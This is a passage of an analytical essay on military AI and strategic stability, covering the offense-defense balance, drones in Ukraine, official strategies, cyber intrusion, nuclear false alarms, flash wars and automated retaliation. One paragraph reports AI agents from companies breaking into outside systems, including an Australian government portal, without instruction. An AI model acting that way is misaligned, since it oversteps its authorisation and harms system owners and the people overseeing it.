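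Hardware still sets limits that outsiders can see. A small interceptor drone with ten minutes of battery power cannot bomb a capital city, whatever software it runs. Exercises also give outsiders some information, and Meserole thought that a Chinese naval test with more than 50 drones had usefully reduced uncertainty about how China might use them. Planning and targeting software is the hardest to judge because it has no range or payload to measure, and an exercise shows only the version in use that day.

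The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied how this sort of ambiguity affects arms control. They ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which is slightly different from Jervis's question about offensive and defensive forces. They also ask how widely armies and economies use the technology, because an inspector checking one weapon may learn secrets about other things that depend on the same technology.

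Long-range rockets show how much the first question can matter. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The United States wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit their missiles.

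When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle because it could approach a satellite. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration later decided they would expose too much about other American space systems.

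Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as hard to limit, because military and civilian systems look alike and armies and companies will use them widely. Their reasoning is persuasive, but it extrapolates from a theory they tested on 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is mostly what AI does.

A defensive purchase does not look aggressive merely because it is hard to distinguish from an offensive one. Suppose a government puts the chance that its neighbour is greedy at 30%. If 80% of peaceful states build forts and only 20% of greedy states do, seeing new forts lowers the government's estimate to about 10%. If both kinds of state would buy the same AI model, the government learns nothing about motives from the purchase, and its estimate stays at 30%. This fits Glaser's objection that governments should not change their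 opinion of a rival without new information. The damage is that a peaceful state loses a way of showing that it is peaceful, while its ability to do harm still grows.

AI could also make a rival's behaviour harder to interpret. The National Interest's *How AI Will Impact Deterrence* describes a hypothetical case in which American software monitors Chinese exercises in the South China Sea, assesses them as the prelude to an attack on Taiwan, and recommends sending aircraft carriers. American officials trust the software because it has processed more data than they could. Chinese leaders then cannot tell whether the carriers are a response to the exercises or part of some other plan, or how much the decision relied on a machine's advice. Chinese leaders have never been able to listen in on American deliberations, but they have long experience of how American officials think. That experience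 would be less useful if the officials were following advice from software that Chinese analysts had never seen.

### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

The case that AI favours attack begins with cheap drones. An attacker who does not mind losing them can send more than the defender can shoot down, and can choose when and where to send them. Targeting software also finds radars, guns and command posts faster than human analysts, which makes them harder for a defender to hide.

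One argument that military AI favours defenders is that attackers have to move. Troops who gather for an assault and cross open ground are easier to see than troops in a trench, and a defender with good sensors and plenty of drones can hit them before they arrive. Software that speeds up targeting makes this easier.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, suggest that both cases can be right at different levels of investment. They asked what happens to the balance when both sides have more of the same weapons, whereas most theorists had treated it as a fixed property of an era's weapons. Their question matters for AI because copying a program costs almost nothing and drones keep getting cheaper.

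In their model of an invasion, the defender spreads its forces evenly along a front because it does not know where the attack will come. The attacker concentrates on a few points, up to a maximum density beyond which its troops get in each other's way. Suppose the front has ten points, the maximum is one unit of force per point, and each defending unit destroys two attacking units. If both sides have one unit in total, the attacker sends its whole force to a single point, where it faces only a tenth of a unit. It loses 0.2 units, and the other 0.8 get through. The results for larger forces are as follows.

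| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When both sides' resources grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can bring more force to the gaps in the defender's line. Further growth helps the defender, who then has enough troops at every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Maginot Line as an example. France did not extend its fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army went round them in 1940. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

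The same pattern appears in their model of zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side finds some at random. If each finds two, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 that the defender missed. The figure rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. AI tools that search for flaws might therefore help attackers for a while and defenders later. They might help defenders sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. The model assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it, which is optimistic for military equipment that stays in service for decades.

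Missile attacks on a ship are an exception to this pattern. If each interceptor hits its target 80% of the time, about two missiles get through when each side fires 10, and about 20 get through when each side fires 100. Defenders cannot easily build a wall of interceptors because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Drone swarms may turn out differently, since defending drones can hover near a target, coordinate and attack several enemies one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that defensive swarms will eventually win.

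### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of how cheap drones affect the offense-defense balance. People still fly or direct most of these drones, so the war offers more evidence about the use of drones in large numbers than about AI. Horowitz and colleagues attribute 75 to 85% of casualties in the front-line zone to drones, and estimate that Ukraine built about four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025.

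For most of the period, the drones have favoured the defender. Both armies use them to watch and attack anything that moves in a wide belt along the front. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, estimates that this "kill zone" reaches about 15 to 20 kilometres from the front line, while the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, puts it at 20 to 50. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that neither army can gather large forces within about 30 kilometres of the front, and that since 2025 Russia has mainly advanced by sending in one to three soldiers at a time, who hide and wait for others to join them. Russia took 22 months to capture the city of Pokrovsk.

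Russian forces gained about 13 square kilometres a day in 2025. In the first four months of 2026 they gained about 2.9 a day, compared with 9.8 in the same months of 2025, excluding areas that Russian soldiers had infiltrated but did not hold. In April 2026 Russia lost more ground than it took. By Fearon's measure of long, indecisive fighting, these figures point clearly to an advantage for defence.

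Drones have also helped attackers by striking air defences and supply trucks. Ukraine has used them to hunt the radars and missile launchers that protect Russian troops, and independent researchers confirmed from images that it destroyed 77 launchers and 23 radars in 2025. With fewer defences in the way, Ukrainian drones could reach further, and by May 2026 they were hitting supply trucks more than 160 kilometres behind the front. These strikes helped prepare counterattacks. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Ukrainian armoured vehicles in these counterattacks got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in March. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres (78 square miles) in five days in February.

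Open Forum's *Ukraine’s drones take the fight to Russia* describes Ukraine's "drone wall", created as a shield, as becoming increasingly offensive. This is an example of poor distinguishability, where defensive and offensive capabilities are hard to tell apart. Ukraine's battle-management software, Delta, combines drone video and other sensor data on one map, which commanders can use to stop an assault or plan one.

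Neither army has made a decisive advance with its drones. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) warns against mistaking a tactical advantage in drones for a strategic breakthrough, and even the Institute for the Study of War, which urges Ukraine's partners to send more support, accepts that neither side can yet carry out large movements. It also credits better planning and Russia's loss of access to the Starlink satellite network for some of Ukraine's gains. Defences also keep changing, and GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds that interceptor drones have greatly weakened Russia's slower attack drones since January 2026.

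On the evidence so far, drones make it harder to take territory and easier to destroy targets well behind the front. A country that mainly fears invasion should be reassured if its neighbour cannot cross the border without heavy losses. But a country that depends on a few airfields, radars or command posts within reach of its neighbour's drones has more to fear from a surprise attack than before. The war also seems to fit the costly middle case between strong defence and strong attack in the model by Bressler and colleagues.

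### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow say

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth is unusually frank about his reasons in the American strategy he signed on 9 January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda that the department issued that day. Hegseth argues that AI will redefine military affairs within a decade, that commercial innovation has made this change a race, and that the United States must build on its lead over its adversaries. He concludes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means AI that does not quite do what its users want.

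The strategy sets up seven projects with short deadlines. One tests new ways of fighting with AI, and another aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". A third is supposed to change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", though the public text does not explain how. The Department of War also wants to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A new board can waive any requirement not set by law, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the obstacles to remove.

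A foreign government has reason to find this alarming because the stated goal is "dominance", which goes beyond self-defense. The 30-day rule also ties American military power to the commercial AI industry, so a model released for office work may reach military units a month later. A Chinese planner therefore has to treat ordinary product launches in California as possible improvements to American forces.

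China's public statements put more weight on the fear of falling behind. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap with the leading militaries, accused the United States of intensifying competition among the major powers, and said it expected warfare to become "intelligent". In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of uncrewed and intelligent combat capabilities. But China had already announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal that goes beyond catching up.

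Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He also said that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. Since then, Russia has put its main effort into the war in Ukraine. In 2025, its Rubikon centre developed methods of cutting Ukrainian supply lines with drones, and the government has since been recruiting university students for a new drone force.

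Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, adds that Russia and Western governments usually mean different things by "deterrence". Russian doctrine treats it as constant military and non-military pressure, in peace and war. A step that Russian officers regard as deterrence may therefore look like coercion to American officials, and the American phrase about "dynamic pressure" could look coercive to Russian officers. Zatsepina argues that the pursuit of AI is already worsening the security dilemma because each side fears falling behind. Zatsepina bases this argument on a close reading of doctrine and official statements, and makes no claim about which AI systems Russia uses in nuclear decisions.

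### Fear or ambition?

Two governments that each want to be stronger than the other would also race, so an arms race is not necessarily a spiral. In a spiral, each government would stop if it trusted the other to stop. In the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier, a government prefers mutual restraint (4) to being the only one armed (3), so enough trust will persuade it to hold back. If it wants superiority for its own sake, those two payoffs are swapped. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is then worth 3p + 1(1 − p) and arming is worth 4p + 2(1 − p). Arming is better by exactly one point whatever the value of p, so reassurance will not stop it.

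Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish these two governments. A frightened state should speed up when its rival does and slow down when the threat recedes. It should choose mainly defensive systems where these are available and affordable, and take a serious interest in limits it can verify. A state that wants superiority will keep going when it is already ahead and lose interest in limits that would end its lead. Private records would help most, as they did when historians reassessed Germany's aims in 1914, but those on AI will probably stay closed for decades.

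The public evidence points to mixed motives. Hegseth's memorandum describes the United States as ahead and wanting to stay there, which fits competition for advantage. He weighs the danger of moving slowly against the danger of faulty AI but never considers whether both sides might slow down, much as Nicholson in 1903 never considered that neither side might build a railway. This omission is weak evidence about American aims, since a minister who wants to speed up his own department has little reason to discuss diplomacy in the same document. A country may also want a lead because it feels unsafe without one. China's complaints about American superiority sound more like fear, but governments usually describe their weapons as a response to someone else's.

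The timing of new systems, which helped scholars trace earlier arms races, is also less useful for military AI. Companies improve their models to win customers, so American and Chinese military AI would each get better even if the other country did nothing. A jump in one side's capabilities is therefore not necessarily a reaction to the other side, although the other side may suspect that it is.

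### Breaking in to keep watch

The difficulty of telling defensive moves from offensive ones is clearest in computer networks. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, called this the "cybersecurity dilemma" in his 2017 book of that name.

Buchanan's argument begins with the time a serious cyberattack takes to prepare. An attacker who wants to shut down a power grid or an air-defence network during a war has to find a way in, learn how the system works and stay hidden inside it. This can take months, so a state that wants the option in a crisis needs to break in during peacetime.

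States also have a defensive reason to break into a rival's computers, which often provide the best warning of its cyberattacks. An intruder can see which tools the rival's hackers are writing and whom they plan to attack. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency broke into computers used by Chinese hackers who had been attacking American military networks, and used what it found to strengthen American defences.

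When a government discovers an intruder in its networks, its technicians can see that someone has entered and perhaps which files the intruder copied, but they usually cannot see why. The access that lets a spy read a system may also let the spy damage it later, sometimes just by sending in more software. Tanks parked behind a border, by contrast, have to move before they can invade. The technicians also do not know how long the intruder has been there or whether they have found every way in. A cautious government will assume that an attack may be coming. One way to find out is to break into the other side's networks, which will cause the same alarm there.

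This dilemma has so far been less dangerous than it sounds. Governments have spied on each other for centuries and mostly treat discovery as a nuisance. When Americans learned in December 2020 that Russian intelligence had hacked several government departments through software made by SolarWinds, one senator called it virtually a declaration of war. The US government responded four months later, mainly with sanctions and the expulsion of ten diplomats.

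The choice of target can also indicate an intruder's purpose. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies. These networks held little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a conflict. Many other targets are more ambiguous. A military command network is worth both spying on and destroying, and a government that finds an intruder there during a crisis may have little time to work out which the intruder intends.

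AI agents complicate this further because they can break into networks without anyone deciding that they should. In 2026, agents run by AI companies entered outside computer systems, including an Australian government portal, without being told to. Suppose a government finds such an agent in one of its networks during a dispute with the country where the company is based. The agent has behaved like a skilled hacker, and the company may have contracts with that country's armed forces. Officials there may say that nobody ordered the intrusion, but they would say the same if they had ordered it. The government may therefore mistake an accident for preparations to attack. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a state preparing an attack can now blame a faulty agent more plausibly than it could a few years ago.

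Some writers propose using such intrusions as a deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes that states threaten to sabotage any AI project that aims at world dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Fujimoto and Benz compare to the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Sabotage could range from cyberattacks on a project to bombing its data centres. The main objection is that nobody can say when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, whereas nuclear deterrence works against an act that everyone can recognise. The computers that train a commercial model can also train a military one, and a rival could mistake ordinary progress for the final step and attack. Each state would also need spies inside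 the other's data centres to judge how close a project was to dominance, and those spies would be hard to tell from saboteurs.

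## Does automated response make war by false alarm more likely?

A government that receives a warning of attack may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. The risk that it responds to a false alarm depends on how often its warning system errs, how sure it must be before acting, and how much time it has to check. Automation can change all three. People have run nuclear warning systems since about 1960, and their record is the obvious standard of comparison.

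### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, gathers warnings of missile attack. By 1979 it combined data from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines with data from radars that track the missiles. It passed the results to the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles.

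On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because test data had got into the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a secret report, which Odom forwarded to the national security adviser (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight.

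By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces did. Brown's report is closer to the events, though he had a reason to reassure the president.

The next alarm, which had a different cause, came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a screen at SAC showed two missiles heading for the United States. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, the count jumped to 200, and in less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first warning, the screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 that had supposedly landed already. NORAD's own display, the satellites and the radars showed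 nothing. SAC called off its alert after 33 minutes.

NORAD had been testing its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip was turning some zeros into twos. Engineers quickly installed a program to catch the error, but when the fault returned on 6 June, the program didn't catch it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

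Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers had rejected the data for three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not fit any plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The command posts' numbers differed partly by luck, because the chip inserted twos at random. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the November 1979 alarm did not look like a local fault, because the same attack appeared on screens in several places.

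During the false alarm on 3 June, the procedures for a high-level alert required an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The best-known false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning centre near Moscow received reports of missile launches from the United States. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner only three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He did not know this for certain, but the computer had reported only five missiles, and he thought a real American attack would begin with many more. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such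 reflections had failed.

How close these alarms came to causing a war is disputed. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. This may be an overstatement, because Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors could still have waited for radar. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, but five years later GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

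The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises a more worrying argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan, that officers might have been quicker to believe one of the false alarms if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis in relations with Moscow. Such a coincidence was possible, since on 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them seemed for a while to be heading for the United States.

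### How much does one alarm prove?

Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, that sensors catch 99% of attacks, and that a false alarm occurs on 1 day in 10,000. Over a million days, there would be about 10 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 100 false alarms. Even with sensors this good, only about 9% of alarms would signal a real attack, because attacks are so rare.

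A second sensor of the same quality helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so if both report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 99.9%. If only the first reports one, the chance falls from 9% to about 0.1%. The Americans followed this principle when they combined satellites with radars, since few things other than a missile set off both.

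The benefit of a second sensor shrinks quickly if the two sensors share errors. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, two alarms mean an attack only about 16% of the time. Even if it repeats one in a hundred, the figure is 91%, compared with 99.9% if their errors are independent. The matching screens in November 1979 added almost no evidence of an attack because they were all displaying the same test data.

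AI could make shared errors more common. Horowitz points out that software for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated data, because there is hardly any data from real attacks. Two programs trained on similar simulations may well make the same mistakes, even if they read different sensors.

An officer can also serve as the second check. If an officer rejects 95% of false alarms but also wrongly rejects 20% of real attacks, an alarm the officer accepts is real about 61% of the time, compared with 9% before. The officer is much worse than a good sensor at recognising real attacks but still improves the decision by using knowledge that is not in the sensor data, such as what a sensible attack would look like. The improvement disappears if automation bias leads the officer to accept whatever the screen shows.

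Real systems have had many more false alarms than this example assumes. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 when duty officers held a conference to assess whether a detection was a threat to North America. Four alarms reached the next level, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the last, which brings in the president. Four in 18 months is about one every 137 days. At the assumed daily risk of attack, only about one in 740 such alarms would be real.

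Nobody knows the true risk of attack, and it rises in a crisis. If it increases tenfold, to 1 in 10,000 a day, the single alarm that meant an attack 9% of the time would mean one about half the time. An officer would then have better reason to believe the alarm, even though the sensor is no more accurate. The same applies to software if someone has updated it with the higher risk of war.

Misjudging how reliable a sensor is can do as much harm as misjudging the rival. If officers think false alarms come once in a million days when they really come once in 10,000, they will take an alarm to mean a 91% chance of attack when the real chance is 9%. Horowitz expects this kind of overconfidence when a technology is new. Later there may be a "trust gap", in which people rely on the technology less than they should.

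### When does it pay to wait?

The response threshold is separate from the accuracy of the warning. Suppose that missing a real attack is 19 times as bad as responding to a false one. If p is the chance that the attack is real, ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of 19p, and responding has an expected loss of 1 − p. Responding is better when p is above 5%, so the 9% alarm triggers a response even though it is probably false.

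A government that follows this rule for 30 years has about a two-in-three chance of responding to at least one false alarm, and about a 10% chance of facing a real attack. The risk of a mistaken response follows from the government's judgement that missing an attack would be much worse, and it exists even if no one panics or miscalculates.

The threshold for responding should depend on the response. It makes sense to start a bomber's engines on very weak evidence, because doing so uses some fuel and disrupts the crew's sleep, while a bomber caught on the ground may never take off. Brown told Carter that SAC took these precautions even when it knew that the data were ambiguous. Launching nuclear missiles at a country that has not attacked would start the war that the missiles were supposed to prevent. If that is as bad as missing a real attack, the threshold for launching is a 50% probability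 that the attack is real.

Fear of a disarming strike lowers the threshold for responding. A government that expects to lose all its weapons in a surprise attack may think that missing one would be 99 times as bad as a mistaken response, so it will respond when the probability of a real attack reaches 1%. A government with well-hidden submarines may think that missing an attack would be only 4 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 20%, so it can ignore the 9% alarm. These thresholds are the same whether officers or software apply them.

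A government can also wait for more evidence. With the original ratio of 19, responding at once to the 9% alarm has an expected loss of about 0.91, compared with about 1.71 for ignoring it. Waiting for an independent second sensor and then doing what it indicates has an expected loss of only about 0.02, plus any loss from the delay if the attack is real. Waiting is the best choice unless the delay would add more than about 10 units of damage in a real attack, which is over half the loss from missing the attack.

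A government whose forces can survive the first few minutes of an attack should wait for better evidence before responding to an alarm. If a government could lose most of its forces in those minutes, its best choice may be to respond to a single doubtful alarm, because better evidence would arrive too late to use. Accuracy therefore matters less to such a government than it should.

Automation can make false alarms more dangerous by removing the delay in which people can find the error. On 3 June 1980 the order to start the engines went out in less than two minutes, while officers were still working out where the data came from. The order did little harm because crews could switch the engines off. A machine that launched missiles at that moment would have acted before anyone discovered the mistake. Even a fairly high threshold for launching would not have prevented this, because the screen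 showed hundreds of incoming missiles.

Designers can prevent a launch on a false alarm by programming the machine to wait for a second sensor. A program that launched only after both satellites and radars detected an attack would not have launched during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and probably not during the one in 1983. The danger is therefore not inherent in software. But governments will be most interested in automated response when they fear that waiting is too dangerous, and that fear also gives them a reason to omit the delay.

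### The flash crash and the "flash war"

So far, only one side has had an automatic response. If its rival has one too, each side's response can set off the other's alarm. In 1980, American journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and start a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive, one official could not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

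Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, gave an early statement of the problem for autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They imagined two hostile swarms of armed drones operating at close range during a crisis, each of which would have to react very quickly or risk destruction. Nobody could test beforehand how the swarms would interact, because neither side would give its software to the other. A software fault or a flash of sunlight misidentified as a rocket could start the shooting. Sunlight also caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983, but Petrov had some minutes to assess it.

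In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz argues that fast weapons may lead a government to attack earlier, or to give up some control over its weapons in advance, if it believes it could lose a conventional war before it has time to think. He repeats the argument in his 2026 article and adds that time pressure makes people rely on intuition instead of careful reasoning. This danger arises if leaders believe the next war will be very fast, even if two machines never fight each other.

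Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, popularised the term "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018). He took it from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

American market regulators published an account of the crash later that year. An investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate set to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them within seconds, often to each other. This increased the trading volume, so the first program sold even faster. At the worst point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. An automatic circuit breaker then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and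 prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

No single program caused the crash, and each did roughly what its owner wanted. There may also have been deception. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel, and prosecutors said he had been doing so on the day of the crash. An enemy would have a stronger motive to deceive an automatic weapon than a trader has to deceive a market.

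Speed alone does not make an exchange of this kind grow. Suppose two automated systems answer each other every two seconds, and commanders need a minute to understand what is happening and stop it. That leaves time for 30 replies. If each reply is 10% stronger than the one before, the last will be about 17 times as strong as the move that began the exchange. If each is 10% weaker, the exchange will almost have died out.

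Schelling's point about the strength of each side's reaction applies here too, but the reactions come much faster. Officers who took half an hour over each reply would need 15 hours to reach the same stage. Their governments could use that time to talk, or to notice that their instructions were making things worse. Machines would keep carrying out a bad instruction until someone could interrupt them.

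The comparison with financial markets is weakest when it comes to stopping an automated escalation. An exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it and can halt them all at once. Rival armed forces have no such authority above them, which is the same anarchy that produces the security dilemma. A government can put a circuit breaker in its own weapons, but it may hesitate to use it if it expects the other side to keep firing. A missile strike also can't be cancelled afterwards, as some trades can be.

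A flash war may also be less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs are built to trade, and each extra trade costs almost nothing, whereas weapons are idle most of the time. A drone has to fly to its target and soon runs out of ammunition or power, and an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Two drone swarms could destroy each other in a minute, but their governments would still have to decide whether to go to war over it.

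For these reasons, a "flash skirmish" seems more plausible than a full war between machines. It would still be dangerous, because leaders would learn that their forces had been in a battle, perhaps with many dead, and might be unable to tell which side's software had started it. Each would be inclined to blame the other. No publicly known clash between two armed forces has followed this pattern, so the argument depends on theory and on the behaviour of markets.

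### Can speed give leaders more time?

Faster software can give leaders more time to think before the missiles land, by recognising an attack earlier. Horowitz argues that faster detection could "buy back time" and make a hasty response to a false warning less likely.

Warning satellites are an earlier case of technology giving officers more time to decide. According to the National Security Archive's account, American radars of the early 1960s could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. The satellites also improved the quality of decisions, because officers could compare their data with the radars'.

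A few minutes matter most when a missile comes from a submarine near the coast. On 3 October 1979 an American radar wrongly identified a falling piece of a rocket as such a missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how William Odom, a White House aide, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Software that had correctly identified the debris two minutes sooner would have spared him much of that problem. If the attack had been real, two extra minutes would have increased the president's remaining time by nearly half.

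Governments can use the time gained by faster warning to respond earlier instead of thinking for longer. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that American planning in the late 1970s came to include launching missiles while an attack was still under way, and that this weakened the older practice of waiting for confirmation. If he was right, the United States used some of the added time this way. Faster missiles on the other side can eliminate the rest.

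Machines also do not tire or panic. Horowitz notes that tired, angry and badly trained people make mistakes in war that cost lives, so automating some of their work could reduce errors. People helped cause the false alarms as well as resolve them. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) cited procedural errors and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages as causes. NORAD afterwards built a separate test site for $16 million and added programs that checked each message for errors. Better automation could therefore have prevented the alarms of June 1980.

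People can also become too used to false alarms. After the third alarm in two weeks, Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let the experience "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who were so good at spotting false data could have dealt with a real attack that came just after false data. Software with a fixed threshold would not become less alert over time, but it would apply that threshold even to a situation its designers had not imagined, and GAO warned that no system can cover every exception.

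Another argument is that armed forces want weapons that work. Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI assume governments will behave foolishly. Modern armed forces test their equipment, and doubts about whether they can test AI properly have slowed its adoption in the United States. Leaders also like to control escalation, so they have reason not to hand the decision to a machine. The American government promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

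This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, where a mistake could destroy the country that made it. It is weaker for drones and computer networks, where armed forces may accept more errors in exchange for speed. In its 2026 strategy, the Pentagon treats testing as an obstacle to fast adoption, which suggests that armed forces do not always put reliability ahead of speed.

Unlike the optimists, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* tentatively concludes that, other things being equal, more automation combined with less human decision-making will probably make inadvertent escalation more likely. The article notes that the debate is still mostly theoretical, and Horowitz agrees that there is too little evidence to settle it. Much of the disagreement disappears, however, once it is clear which tasks the machine is supposed to do quickly.

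### Detection, defence and retaliation

An armed force can use automation to detect an attack, to defend against it or to retaliate for it. A false alarm has very different results in each case.

| Task that a machine performs quickly | Result of a false alarm | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Officers spend time on an attack that isn't happening | Check other sources and stand down |
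| Shooting at incoming weapons | Interceptors are wasted, or they hit an aircraft or ship by mistake | Stop firing and explain the mistake |
| Retaliating against the attacker | The machine attacks a country that has done nothing | Very little, since most missiles cannot be called back |

Fast detection is the safest of these, as long as people use the extra time to check the alarms. It can still do harm if it produces more alarms than they can examine, or if they trust it so much that they stop looking for other evidence.

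The American navy has used the Phalanx, a fast automated defensive gun, on its ships since 1980, and it has sometimes hit friendly forces by mistake. In 1991 the American frigate Jarrett's Phalanx fired at a decoy cloud released by the battleship Missouri and hit the Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target in an exercise, and the crew had to eject. Neither accident caused a political crisis, but the victims were on the same side, so these cases are limited evidence of how a rival would react. Air defences with a longer range can do much more damage, as they did in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns.

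A defence of this kind only shoots at things that come close, so its errors pose little danger to a rival that stays away. The risk is greater if the system also attacks launch sites, because a false alarm may then cause it to hit the rival's territory, which the rival will see as an unprovoked attack. The same difference exists between software that blocks an intruder from a computer network and software that breaks into the intruder's own network in return.

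Of the military responses that could be automated, retaliation gains the least from speed, and an error in it would do the most harm. A missile launched a day after an attack can destroy the same city as one launched within a minute, so the threat of it should deter just as well. Automating retaliation helps only if the government expects to lose its weapons, or its ability to give orders, before it has decided what to do.

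## Does an automated threat deter better than a human one?

Retaliation gains little from speed, but a government might still want to automate it, because a threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe. Once an attacker has destroyed a country's cities, carrying out the threat would bring nobody back and would invite another attack on whatever is left. A sensible leader might hesitate, and an attacker who expects hesitation may take the risk. The doubt is greater when one country promises to defend another. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recall that Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

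A machine could remove this doubt. Once a government has switched on a computer programmed to launch after an attack, nobody has to decide whether launching still makes sense. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who calls this perhaps the most extreme way for a state to tie its hands, since a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". An attacker who knows that retaliation is certain has no reason to attack, so the machine should never have to launch.

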